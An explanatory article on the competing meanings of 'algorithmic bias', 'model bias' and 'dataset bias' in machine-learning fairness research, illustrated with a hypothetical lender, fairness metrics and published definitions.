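# What "algorithmic bias" and "model bias" mean in fairness research, and why their ambiguity makes studies hard to compare

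## What do fairness researchers mean by "bias"?

"Algorithmic bias" and "model bias" are terms from research on fairness in machine learning, which studies how automated predictions treat different groups of people. Researchers use them when, for example, a face-recognition system fails more often on women than on men, or a credit model rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from another. The word "bias" is much older than the field. Statisticians, psychologists, lawyers and the people who built early learning programs each used it in their own way, and all of those uses are still current. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) surveyed them in *Bias in Machine Learning* and found that authors do not always define the word, and that their definitions sometimes contradict each other.

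### A lender and its model

Suppose a lender wants to predict who will repay a loan. It has records of past loans, each listing facts about the borrower (income, property, credit history) and whether the borrower repaid. These records are the dataset. A programmer feeds them to a learning algorithm, a procedure that searches for a rule connecting the facts to the outcome. Least squares, the method behind ordinary line-fitting, is a familiar example. The resulting rule is the model. It gives each new applicant a score, and the lender approves everyone above some cutoff.

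Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, describe a learning algorithm L that is applied to a dataset D to produce a model M. They use "algorithm" and "model" interchangeably because, they say, discussions of algorithmic bias are essentially always about M. But many readers will take "algorithm" to mean L. L and M are easy to tell apart in practice, since the same L applied to two banks' records would produce two different models.

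A protected attribute is a characteristic that ought not to determine a decision, such as whether an applicant gets a loan. Sex and race are the usual examples, and *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) also lists color, religion, disability and family status. Deleting a protected attribute from the dataset does little good, because the remaining data can stand in for it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such correlation is almost useless for predicting a person's sex, but combining many of them from a browsing history can make the prediction much more accurate.

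### Biased compared with what?

In everyday English, calling something biased is a criticism. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, proposed a more neutral meaning, in which bias is deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, such as the true value of an estimated quantity, or it may be moral or legal.

Danks and London use the job market as an example, citing US government figures in which women held 7.8% of jobs in aerospace engineering and 97% of those in speech and language pathology. Both occupations are statistically biased relative to the population as a whole. Women were about 47% of employed Americans in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and an interviewee in Axios' *It's a woman's economy now* (2026) still put them at 95% of speech-language pathologists. Whether either occupation is morally biased can't be determined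 from these percentages. Danks and London suggest that a shortage of women is more likely to reflect discrimination than a shortage of men is, given the history of workplace discrimination against women, but they allow that something objectionable may be keeping men out of speech pathology.

The same outcome can be biased by one standard and not by another. Suppose women earn 8% of aerospace degrees. An employer whose aerospace engineers are 8% women then deviates from the general population but not from the pool of graduates. Danks and London describe a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh, which may match Pittsburgh traffic well but still be biased for use across the United States. They also describe a forced choice between standards, which a lender could face. If sex helps predict repayment but the law forbids using it, the lender's model must deviate from either the legal standard,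 by using sex, or the statistical one, by ignoring it.

Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, argue that defining bias as "deviation from a standard" is too broad, because crimes deviate from the standard of legal behavior but are not usually called biases. They prefer the philosopher Thomas Kelly's account, which defines bias as the violation of a symmetry that the context calls for, such as treating men and women alike. They are probably right about how English speakers use the word, but the difference is small for fairness work. Nearly all the claims at issue already compare groups, and anyone who alleges a violated symmetry still has to specify which one, as Waters and Honenberger ask.

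### The statistical, inductive and social senses

In statistics, an estimator (a method for calculating an estimate from data) is biased if its estimates are too high or too low on average. Its bias is E[θ̂] − θ, where E[θ̂] is the average estimate over many samples and θ is the true value. If 70% of the lender's applicants would repay, and its method gives 75% on average, the bias is five percentage points. An estimator can be biased in this sense without treating anyone unfairly. Statisticians sometimes deliberately accept a small bias because the estimates may then vary less between samples and typically be closer to the true value.

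Machine-learning researchers also use "bias" in a sense that goes back to a 1980 paper by Tom Mitchell. Infinitely many rules fit any set of loan records perfectly, but most of them just memorize past borrowers and predict poorly for new ones. To choose among the rules, a learning algorithm needs an assumption that the records alone do not supply, such as that the chance of repayment rises steadily with income. That assumption is called an inductive bias, and no learner can generalize without one. Inductive bias also affects statistical bias. In *How to Shift Bias*, Turney showed for a simple model of guessing that a maximally strong inductive bias gives the smallest statistical bias when the assumption is correct and the largest when it is wrong.

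Fairness researchers mostly use "bias" in a social sense, to mean unfair treatment of groups of people. Hagendorff and Fabi observe in *Why we need biased AI* (2022) that the word has become a synonym for all kinds of unjust machine behavior. Unequal treatment is not necessarily unfair. A lender's model exists to treat applicants differently, and Hellström and colleagues point out that refusing people with very low incomes is technically the same operation as refusing people of a certain ethnicity. The difference lies in a judgment, which societies write into law and custom, about which facts a lender may consider.

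Reducing social bias can mean adding inductive bias. Suppose the lender demands a model that makes mistakes equally often for women and for men. The learning algorithm must now discard every rule that breaks this condition, however well it fits the records. This narrower choice of rules is a stronger inductive bias. Hellström and colleagues describe this as fighting bad bias with good. The shared vocabulary also makes the literature harder to search. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, had to set aside papers on inductive bias, sampling bias and the bias-variance trade-off before they could review those on fairness.

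### Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition

*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, predates most of this research and gives an influential definition of the social sense of bias. It reserves the word for computer systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favor of others. A system must meet both conditions to count as biased. A random glitch that denies one applicant a loan is not systematic. A credit program that turns down people who consistently fail to pay their bills is systematic but not unfair, while one that marks down applicants with ethnic surnames is both systematic and unfair.

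This definition requires a bias to be unfair, so it rules out harmless biases. Danks and London accept that harmless biases are common and that some biases are useful. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about the lender's model and still disagree about whether to call it biased.

Friedman and Nissenbaum then sorted bias by where it comes from:

- **Preexisting bias** has its roots in institutions, practices and attitudes that were there before the system. If loan officers used to give women worse terms, more women will have struggled to repay, and the lender's records will reflect that.
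- **Technical bias** comes from technical constraints and design decisions. A lender might approve only those applicants about whom the model is confident. Groups with few past borrowers give the model less to go on, so it turns more of them away.
- **Emergent bias** appears in use, when a system meets people or circumstances that its designers did not plan for. A model built on the records of city borrowers may go wrong when the lender expands into farming country.

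Any of the three could produce the same pattern of refusals, so counting refusals is not enough to tell them apart.

### Counting decisions and errors

Most fairness measures start from a table of decisions and outcomes. Here are invented results for 100 women and 100 men who applied to the lender.

| | Would repay: approved | Would repay: refused | Would default: approved | Would default: refused |
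|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 42 | 18 | 2 | 38 |
| Men | 54 | 6 | 14 | 26 |

The base rate, the share of a group who would repay, is 60% for both women and men. Accuracy, the share of applicants the model classifies correctly, is (42 + 38) / 100 = 80% for women and (54 + 26) / 100 = 80% for men.

The true positive rate, the share approved among applicants who would repay, is 70% for women (42 of 60) and 90% for men (54 of 60). The false positive rate, the share approved among applicants who would default, is 5% for women (2 of 40) and 35% for men (14 of 40). The model makes 20 mistakes about each group, but 18 of its mistakes about women are rejecting someone who would repay, while 14 of its mistakes about men are approving someone who would default.

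Demographic parity requires the lender to approve both groups at the same rate, whether or not the applicants would repay. With Ŷ = 1 for approval and A for the protected attribute, this means P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). The lender fails this requirement because it approves 44% of women and 68% of men. It also fails a looser version based on the "80% rule" in the legal literature, which requires the ratio of the lower approval rate to the higher one to be at least 0.8. Here the ratio is 44/68, or about 0.65.

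Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. The lender meets neither requirement. Hardt and colleagues also defined a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in each group (equal true positive rates). Gaps in accuracy or error rates are performance disparities, and gaps in approval rates are prediction disparities.

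Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds as a replacement for demographic parity, and repeated two existing objections to demographic parity. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully among men and carelessly among women, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. And if men and women repay at different rates, even a model that predicted every repayment correctly would violate it.

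Accuracy and equalized odds, however, both treat the recorded outcomes as the truth. Suppose the lender had trained its model to imitate loan officers' past decisions instead of predicting repayment. The model could then have identical error rates for women and men and still, as Hellström and colleagues warn, be as biased as the officers were. Demographic parity does not depend on the records in this way, because it rests on a separate assumption about how the world should be.

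A real lender could not fill in the table, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Fazelpour and Danks discuss this gap as the "selective labels problem". Of the measures above, the lender could calculate only the approval rates directly from its records.

### From harm to a complete claim

Researchers commonly divide the harms caused by biased systems into two kinds. Allocational harms arise when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs, unfairly among social groups. Representational harms arise when a system depicts some groups less favorably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognize that they exist. These definitions roughly follow *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020).

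Turning away women who would have repaid a loan is an allocational harm. Illustrating every article about business owners on the lender's website with pictures of men would be a representational harm. Even here, usage is unsettled. Some of the taxonomies that *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) compares list things systems do, and another lists the effects on people.

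Danks and London want anyone who alleges bias to specify the standard and to consider the source. Blodgett and colleagues want to know which system behaviors are harmful, in what ways, to whom, and why. Between them, these demands give four things that a complete claim of bias can state:

- the standard from which something deviates
- the manifestation, or what the model observably does
- the affected group
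- the origin, or what caused the manifestation

For the lender, such a claim might be that the model disadvantages women under equal opportunity, because it refuses 30% of the women who would repay but only 10% of the men who would, and that it does so because the dataset includes too few women. The table does not contain the evidence needed to support that explanation.

The usual labels specify only one or two of the four elements: the affected group, the origin, the manifestation and the standard. "Gender bias" specifies the affected group, or at least the attribute that divides the groups. "Dataset bias" specifies an origin. Some authors use "algorithmic bias" for a manifestation and others use it for an origin, and none of the three labels specifies the standard.

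## Does "algorithmic bias" name what a model does or where the problem began?

Li and colleagues, who reviewed 415 papers on bias, point out that "model bias" and "algorithmic bias" can each mean two things. The bias may appear in the model, meaning that its outputs or errors differ between groups, or it may come from the model, meaning that the model or the algorithm that trained it is the cause. The first can easily happen without the second. For example, if a lender's records are wrong about women, even a flawless learning algorithm trained on them will produce a model that repeats the error.

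Li and colleagues call "algorithmic bias" and "model bias" ambiguous, but then immediately list them with "dataset bias" as names that indicate the source of a bias. Under several published definitions, the two terms do not indicate the source.

### Definitions by output

Fazelpour and Danks define algorithmic bias as systematic deviation in an algorithm's output, performance or impact, relative to some norm. The definition does not mention causes, which they discuss separately. Their running example is a university that predicts which students will succeed. Suppose it defines success by first-year grades, and minority students face extra difficulties in their first year. A model used for admissions or financial aid could then disadvantage those students more than a model of second-year grades would, even if every grade in the data were correct. Or suppose the university measures students'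 needs with a survey given out only at its counseling service. The data will include few students who never go there, and the model will probably predict less well for them. Fazelpour and Danks count both as algorithmic bias, although the first problem began with the choice of what to predict and the second with data collection.

They add that the same code could be unbiased at one university and biased at another. This makes sense if bias depends on how predictions compare with a standard in a particular place, but it would be strange if bias were a defect in the code.

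*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 35 studies, uses a narrower definition based on a model's outputs. It defines algorithmic bias as systematic differences in a model's accuracy or calibration across groups that differ in characteristics such as race, sex or age. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 80% of the people given an 80% chance of repaying a loan do repay it. If 80% of the men with that score repay but 90% of the women do, the model underestimates the women's chance of repaying.

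The remedies in Gadhoumi and colleagues' review fit this reading. Ten of the 35 studies changed the data before training, mostly by rebalancing the groups. Nine changed the training procedure, and eight adjusted the finished model or its outputs. Gadhoumi and colleagues treat all of these as ways to reduce bias in algorithms. If "algorithmic bias" meant only bias that the algorithm introduced, it would be odd for so many of the remedies to change the data.

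Gadhoumi and colleagues say they define "bias" to minimize ambiguity, but they mean confusion with statistical estimation bias. Their definition is also narrower than the evidence they collected, because the fairness metrics in their studies included demographic parity, which measures neither accuracy nor calibration.

*Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (2020), an introductory survey, also defines bias by output, as the inclination or prejudice of an AI system's decision for or against a person or group. It then covers how bias enters systems and how it shows up in their data. This order is sensible as long as readers remember that, under the survey's definition, the data are a possible cause of bias and not the bias itself.

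### Bias that the algorithm adds

The much-cited *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known definition of algorithmic bias by origin: bias that is "not present in the input data and is added purely by the algorithm". Mehrabi and colleagues took the definition from an earlier article about bias on the Web. Algorithmic bias is fifteenth in their list of 23 types of bias, which appears under the heading "Bias in Data" even though this type is, by definition, not in the input data.

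The same survey also uses "bias" for outputs. In their introduction, Mehrabi and colleagues call an algorithm unfair if its decisions are skewed toward a particular group. Their example is COMPAS, a program that estimates for US courts how likely a person is to commit another crime. They describe it as biased against African-Americans but do not claim there that the software added the bias. Later they trace part of the problem to the data, because police watch minority communities more closely and COMPAS treats a person's earlier arrests, and arrests of friends and family, as signs of risk. That part would not be algorithmic bias under their own definition.

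*A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that comes closer. Doctors use a formula called MELD to help decide who gets a liver transplant. One of its inputs is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Women typically have less creatinine than men, but MELD applies the same reference standard to both. It therefore underestimates women's kidney problems and lowers their chance of a transplant. The formula would produce this error even if every measurement were correct.

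Mehrabi and colleagues would probably classify this case as "aggregation bias", which covers a single model applied to groups that differ in relevant ways. Their example is HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes whose results differ between ethnic groups and between men and women. They note that one model may suit some groups poorly even when the training data represent all groups equally. This bias need not be in the data, yet the survey lists it separately from algorithmic bias, so the narrow definition is hard to apply even to the cases that seem to fit it best.

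The word "purely" also makes the definition hard to apply, because many biases have mixed causes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses regression to attribute 79.42% of the bias in COMPAS's output to the dataset and 20.58% to the model. Read strictly, the definition excludes all of this bias because the input was already biased, though a looser reading would count the model's share as algorithmic bias.

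### Two answers about one lender

Among the lender's applicants in one income band, 90% of women and 90% of men repay their loans. But clerks used to mark a woman as having defaulted after a single late payment, while overlooking late payments by men, so the records show 70% of the women repaying and 90% of the men.

The learning algorithm reproduces these rates accurately, so the model gives women in this band a 70% chance of repaying and men a 90% chance. (Deleting sex from the records might change little.) The lender approves everyone whose predicted chance is above 80%, so every man in the band gets a loan and no woman does.

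On the output reading, the model is algorithmically biased because it approves all of the men who would repay and none of the women who would. On the narrow origin reading it is not, because the gap of 20 percentage points was already in the records and the algorithm only copied it. Two auditors could agree on every fact in the case and still disagree about whether the model is algorithmically biased.

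An auditor who uses the narrow definition must also decide whether the algorithm includes the lender's cutoff. The cutoff turned a 20-point difference in predictions into the complete exclusion of women. With a cutoff of 65%, the lender would have approved everyone in the band using the same predictions. If the cutoff is part of the algorithm, the algorithm made the disparity larger, and this example resembles the mixed case of COMPAS.

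Now suppose the clerks had kept accurate records, but few women had borrowed. The records show that 18 of 20 women and 810 of 900 men repaid, which is 90% of each group. The lender is cautious, so it allows for chance variation by subtracting two standard errors from each group's repayment rate, and it approves the group if the result is above 80%. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the repayment rate and n is the number of past borrowers.

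| | Past borrowers | Repaid | Standard error | Rate minus two standard errors | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20 | 90% | 6.7 points | 77% | Refuse |
| Men | 900 | 90% | 1.0 point | 88% | Approve |

No record is wrong, and the recorded repayment rates are identical. The lender's cautious rule created the disparity, but only because the dataset had so few women. One researcher might call this algorithmic bias and another dataset bias, without either being wrong about what happened.

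Knowing where a bias began does not settle who is to blame for it. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on these terms, distinguishes where a bias is located from who is morally or legally responsible for it. It concludes that bias can originate at several stages, including the design of the algorithm. A lender whose model copies its clerks' errors could truthfully report that it had found no algorithmic bias in the narrow sense, while still refusing loans to women who would repay them.

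### Bias anywhere in a system's life

"Algorithmic bias" is also shorthand for problems at any step, from framing the task to using the finished system, so it covers both causes and effects. Liu and colleagues, who reviewed 467 papers on fairness in medical AI, define "AI bias" as bias that occurs at any stage of development, from data collection to implementation. Their example is a pulse oximetry algorithm, which estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood from light shone through the skin and is less accurate for people with darker skin. This example describes a performance disparity without identifying the stage that caused it. The cause might be the sensor, the makers' choice of people to test it on, or the calculation.

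Liu and colleagues distinguish "data bias" from "algorithmic bias", but these labels may not separate problems by origin. In the papers they reviewed, researchers often measured data bias by checking whether some groups were underrepresented, and frequently identified algorithmic bias by comparing the model's performance between groups. Underrepresentation can cause a gap in performance, so a single problem could count as both. Liu and colleagues also report that the causes mostly remained elusive, though some studies looked for them. So a finding of "algorithmic bias" in this literature usually does not mean that anyone has traced the bias to the algorithm.

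*Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) reports that reviews commonly sort bias by whether it emerges from the data, the model or algorithm, or users' interaction with the system. One of its examples of interaction bias is "generative bias", in which a model produces skewed content. The term describes a model's output, so this classification also mixes what a model does with where the bias began.

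Danks and London also use "algorithmic bias" as an umbrella term in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, but they organize it more systematically, describing five ways it can arise.

| Route | How the bias arises | An example they give |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data deviate from the population or the standard that matters | The self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh |
| Focus | The algorithm uses information it should not use, or ignores information that would help | A model uses a characteristic that the law puts off limits |
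| Processing | The algorithm itself departs from statistical neutrality | A designer chooses a biased estimator because it varies less on small samples |
| Transfer context | Someone uses the model outside the setting for which its makers intended it | A rural clinic adopts a system from a research hospital |
| Interpretation | A person or another system misreads the output | A surveillance system misunderstands what a person's "surveillance value" score measures |

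Only the processing route clearly matches the narrow definition by Mehrabi and colleagues. It is also the route that Danks and London find least worrying. They say that many cases of processing bias, perhaps most, are deliberate, because designers use one bias to compensate for another. A designer may smooth a model's estimates so that it doesn't fit random noise in the data. Or an autonomous weapon may have an "ethical governor" that stops it from firing near a protected historical site, even at a target it would otherwise attack. Both biases come from the algorithm and serve a good purpose. Using "algorithmic bias" only for what the algorithm adds would therefore include many biases that nobody wants to remove and leave out most of what worries the public.

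Danks and London concede that transfer context bias is arguably the user's bias and not the algorithm's. They include it because, they argue, people already call many such cases "algorithmic bias". That is a fair account of usage, but it makes the label depend on what the system's makers intended. For example, a self-driving car that learned to drive in the United States might make dangerous mistakes in Britain, where traffic keeps to the left. This is transfer context bias if its makers meant it for American roads, but arguably training data bias if they meant it for the whole world, even though the car, the data and the mistakes are the same.

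Danks and London tried to clarify a public debate in which, they wrote, the term had come to have "little coherent content". Their five routes help identify where a bias came from, but Danks and London call the result of every route "algorithmic bias", so the term alone doesn't show which route led to the bias in a given system.

### Separate names for the result and its causes

Hellström and colleagues propose a cleaner split. They distinguish bias in the pipeline, the series of steps that leads to a model, from the bias of the model that results. They sort the pipeline's biases into three groups:

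- The world may already be biased before anyone collects data, for instance because women have held few senior jobs.
- Bias can enter as people produce the dataset. They choose what to record and predict, measure it, select a sample and label the examples, and may also feed in the output of other biased tools.
- Learning brings its own biases, including inductive bias, the effects of settings that a designer picks by hand, and "uncertainty bias", which arises when a system acts only on predictions of which it is confident.

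Hellström and colleagues propose the name "model bias" for bias that appears in the finished model. They chose this over "algorithmic bias" because they wanted a broader term, and they thought people typically use "algorithmic bias" for the effects of biased systems on society. If nearly all the training pictures of snowmobiles also show snow, for example, a classifier may learn to rely on the snow and fail to recognize a snowmobile indoors. They count this as model bias even though it is not, at first sight, social discrimination.

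Under this proposal, "model bias" names a result, whatever its cause. Separating the result from its cause is useful because bias in the pipeline does not always produce bias in the model, and may even reduce it. People who label loan applications for training might reject members of some group out of prejudice. They might instead approve members of that group "too often" out of kindness, which Hellström and colleagues say could count as a good bias in some contexts.

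Their category of "inherited bias" shows that even a correct account of where a bias began holds only for a particular system. In their example, a smile detector is biased with respect to age, and a second system learns from its output. The fault is model bias in the detector, but it reaches the second system as part of the data.

Other researchers use the two terms for different levels without saying so. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor, 2025), a study of systems that recognize facial expressions, defines model bias by a model's output, as a systematic error in decision-making that produces unfair outcomes. The first of the five sources of bias in models that it lists is "algorithmic bias", which it says occurs when a model overfits to a dominant group in the training data (fits that group's examples so closely that it does worse on others). In this usage, model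 bias is an effect and algorithmic bias is one of its causes. But a group can be dominant only because of how people assembled the dataset, so this cause does not lie wholly in the algorithm either.

Shortly before that list, Hosseini and colleagues use "algorithmic bias" more broadly. They describe studies in which unfair outcomes persisted despite efforts to fix the data, and conclude that algorithmic bias is embedded in models' architectures and learning mechanisms, "not just in the data". Here the term seems to mean unfair outcomes that come from both the data and the models. Hosseini and colleagues also cite Mehrabi and colleagues for the idea that algorithmic bias reflects a model's assumptions, which sounds more like inductive bias than the survey's 2019 definition.

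Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, noticed the same pattern in another review, which listed six sources of bias, including algorithmic bias, and called each one a bias. They guessed, charitably, that the review meant prejudices rooted in systematic errors. They themselves use "bias" only for systematic error, so they accept that a real difference between groups, correctly measured, is not a bias, even if it is unfair to the people concerned. Suppose that women repay less often because employers pay them less, and that the lender's model predicts this correctly. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski would not call the model biased, but Fazelpour and Danks could if the standard were a moral one.

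### "Model bias" in reinforcement learning

"Model bias" also has a meaning in reinforcement learning that is unrelated to groups of people. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Real trials can be slow or expensive, so some agents first learn a model of their surroundings, which predicts what will happen after each action, and then practice inside it. "Model bias" is the error in those predictions.

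*Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a formal definition. Start the real environment, e, and the learned model, f, in the same state, and let the same policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) run in both. At a given step, the real environment is in state s and the agent takes action a, while the model's imagined version is in state ŝ with action â. The model bias is

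E[‖e(s, a) − f(ŝ, â)‖₂],

the average distance between where the environment goes next and where the model predicts it will go. If a robot's model puts it 2.0 meters from a wall when it is really 1.7 meters away, the error at that step is 0.3 meters.

Such errors matter because an agent can learn to exploit them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent with a faulty model may settle on behavior that works in the model's predictions but not in the actual environment. The word "model" also means something different here. In the lending example, the model scores applicants and the lender acts on the scores. In reinforcement learning, the model only predicts the results of actions, and the policy chooses which actions to take.

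### How much does context help?

The ambiguity is less of a problem when readers can tell which meaning an author intends, and they often can. Nobody reading about robots and imagined trajectories will think that "model bias" refers to racial discrimination. Gadhoumi and colleagues, and Fazelpour and Danks, define their terms near the start. A paper's methods can also clarify the meaning. If researchers report only that a model's error rate is higher for one group, they have measured a manifestation, whatever they call it.

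Readers can sometimes tell from a single sentence which meaning is intended. "We reduced algorithmic bias by rebalancing the dataset" makes good sense on the output reading and very little on the narrow origin reading, so a charitable reader will choose the output reading. "Unfair outcomes remained after we corrected the data, which points to algorithmic bias" must be about origin.

But Li and colleagues argue that titles, abstracts, introductions and related-work sections often lack the context needed for a precise reading, and that the vagueness can last through a whole paper if neither the problem statement nor the evaluation clears it up. They illustrate the first point with two papers and the second with one, so the examples do not show how often context fails. They were also still able to classify the paper they cite as vague throughout, recording what it called "algorithmic bias" as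 a performance disparity.

That suggests that context shows what a biased model does more clearly than where the bias began. A careful reader can work out from the evaluation what the researchers measured, but the evaluation often doesn't identify the cause, which leaves only the word "algorithmic" as a clue. "The lender's model shows algorithmic bias against women" could naturally describe either the model's behavior or the source of the problem. A reader who takes it to mean the source may conclude that the lender needs a new learning algorithm, even if the fault lies in how its clerks recorded late payments.

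## What do "gender bias" and "racial bias" say that "dataset bias" does not?

"Gender bias" and "racial bias" identify the people affected, while "dataset bias" identifies where the bias comes from. Li and colleagues found that researchers use both kinds of name for the problems they study, and they give this mixture as one reason the terminology is ambiguous.

The same bias can be named both for the group it affects and for its cause. *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias* (Adeli, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that predicts people's gender from photos of their faces. It may work less well for some races because its training set has fewer pictures of them. This is racial bias because the program makes more errors for some races, and it is dataset bias because the shortage of pictures causes those errors. A reader might also mistakenly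 call it gender bias because the program predicts gender.

The grid below crosses two attributes with two origins.

| | The problem began in the data | The problem began in the model or learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Gender** | Most training photos of shoppers show women, so the model tends to guess that a shopper is a woman | The model guesses that shoppers are women even more often than the photos would justify |
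| **Race** | A gender classifier makes more mistakes about some races because few of its training photos show them | A diabetes model interprets a blood test in the same way for every ethnic group, although normal results differ between groups |

Zhao, Wang and colleagues reported in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) that their datasets contained "significant gender bias" and that models trained on them amplified it. Li and colleagues quote this finding, and the cases in the gender row illustrate it. Suppose women are 60% of the shoppers in both the training photos and a set of new photos, but the model labels 75% of the new shoppers as women. The data can explain the 60%, and the other 15 percentage points are amplification. "Gender bias" covers both the imbalance in the data and the amplification. The diabetes case is the HbA1c example from Mehrabi and colleagues' survey.

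It is often hard to tell whether a bias comes from the data or the model. *Attention IoU* (2025) examines models trained on CelebA, a collection of face photos with labels such as "blond hair" and "male". It uses attention maps, which show the parts of a picture that influence a model, and reports a link between blond hair and the "male" attribute that the dataset's labels do not contain. This looks like gender bias from the model, but the link could still have come from unlabeled features of the photos.

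### What eleven papers meant by their labels

Li and colleagues compared the bias that eleven papers claimed to address with the bias that the papers' methods actually addressed. They sorted the biases actually addressed into performance disparities (the model is more accurate for some groups) and prediction disparities (the model gives some groups a certain output more often).

- **"Racial bias"** was a performance disparity in *Racial Faces in the Wild* (2019), by Wang, Deng and colleagues.
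- **"Gender bias"** was a prediction disparity in three papers: *Men Also Like Shopping*; *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2019), by Wang, Zhao and colleagues; and *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2020), by Wang, Qinami and colleagues. It covered both disparities in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Face Recognition Using the von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model* (2022), by Conti, Noiry and colleagues, and in *PASS* (2021), by Dhar, Gleason and colleagues, who also wrote of "skintone bias".
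- **"Algorithmic bias"** was a performance disparity in *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure* (2019), by Amini, Soleimany and colleagues.
- **"Dataset bias"** was a performance disparity for Adeli and colleagues and in *Learning to Learn across Diverse Data Biases in Deep Face Recognition* (2022), by Liu, Yu and colleagues. It was a prediction disparity in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021), by Lee, Kim and colleagues, and for Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*.

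Li and colleagues picked these papers as illustrations from the 415 they reviewed, so the list can't show how often each label has each meaning. It does show that papers can share a label without sharing a subject. Adeli and colleagues' paper and Ragonesi and colleagues' paper are both about "dataset bias", but the first studies faces, while the leading example in the second is a program that sorts colored shapes and involves no people. *Racial Faces in the Wild* and the paper by Liu, Yu and colleagues have different labels, but both concern uneven accuracy in face recognition.

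### Three findings of "racial bias" in language software

Group-named terms are just as loose in research on language. Blodgett and colleagues describe three behaviors that researchers have presented as self-evident cases of "racial bias":

- Word embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, so that a program can measure how close two words are. Names associated with African Americans were closer to unpleasant words than names associated with European Americans were.
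- Sentiment analysis software, which rates the emotion in a text, gave different intensity scores to sentences depending on which group's names they contained.
- Toxicity detectors, which look for abusive posts, scored tweets as more offensive if they had features of African-American English.

Blodgett and colleagues distinguish work on racial bias expressed in text from work on bias against the text's authors. The sentiment test varies the people a sentence mentions, while the toxicity test varies the dialect, so the people at risk are those who write in a particular dialect, whatever their subject. A forum's software could ignore names completely and still delete harmless posts by Black users.

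The toxicity finding may also be a case of dataset bias. Blodgett and colleagues cite an experiment by Sap and colleagues in which people labeled tweets for toxicity. Those told about possible differences in dialect were significantly less likely to label tweets in African-American English as offensive. So some of the detectors' behavior could come from the labels on their training data, which a developer told only of "racial bias" would have no reason to check.

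### Too few examples, or a misleading pattern

"Dataset bias" is more specific about where the bias comes from, but it also has several meanings. Adeli and colleagues use it to mean having too few examples to cover the full range of an attribute, such as skin color. When they trained an ordinary neural network to classify gender, its accuracy depended on the person's skin shade.

Ragonesi and colleagues use the term for a correlation between an attribute and the correct answer. In their example, every shape in the training set has its own color. A model can then get perfect marks by learning the colors and ignoring the shapes, but it will fail when it meets a shape in a new color. Their remedy is to make the model's internal representation of each picture, Z, carry no information about the attribute, C. Formally, they want I(Z, C) = 0, where I is mutual information, a measure of how much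 one variable reveals about another. In practice they train the model to minimize

L_task + λ I(Z, C),

where L_task measures its errors on the main task and λ sets how heavily to penalize information about color.

A dataset can have too few records of one group without a correlation between group and outcome, or the correlation without the shortage. Suppose a lender has records of 900 men and 100 women, and 80% of each group repaid. Women are scarce, but sex and repayment are uncorrelated. Now suppose it has records of 500 men, 90% of whom repaid, and 500 women, 70% of whom repaid. The groups are equal in size, but sex predicts repayment. Collecting more women's records would fix the shortage in the first dataset, but it would not remove the correlation in the second unless the new records followed a different pattern.

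Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, give the two problems separate names, "representational" and "stereotypical" dataset bias. LAION-5B is a collection of billions of captioned web images that developers use to train image generators. The researchers sampled about a million links and analyzed the 79,902 usable faces they found. Between 50% and 60% of the faces were white, and most were male, which is representational bias. Men were also overrepresented among angry faces and women among happy ones, which is stereotypical bias. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (the maximum), the association was 0.42 between men and anger and 0.19 between women and happiness.

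### Datasets that a program can recognize

In computer vision, "dataset bias" often means the traits that make a dataset recognizable. This usage owes much to *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011), which introduced a game called "Name That Dataset". Torralba and Efros trained a classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets to identify which dataset new images came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. If all the datasets were fair samples of the visual world, the task should have been very difficult.

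Even pictures of a single kind of object gave their source away. With cars cropped from five datasets, the classifier scored 61%, against 20% by chance. One dataset favored side views, for example, and another favored racing cars. Torralba and Efros suggested four causes of such differences:

- **Selection bias:** a dataset prefers certain kinds of images, such as street scenes.
- **Capture bias:** photographers tend to take pictures of an object in similar ways.
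- **Label bias:** people give different names to the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn".
- **Negative set bias:** the examples of what an object is not fail to represent the rest of the world.

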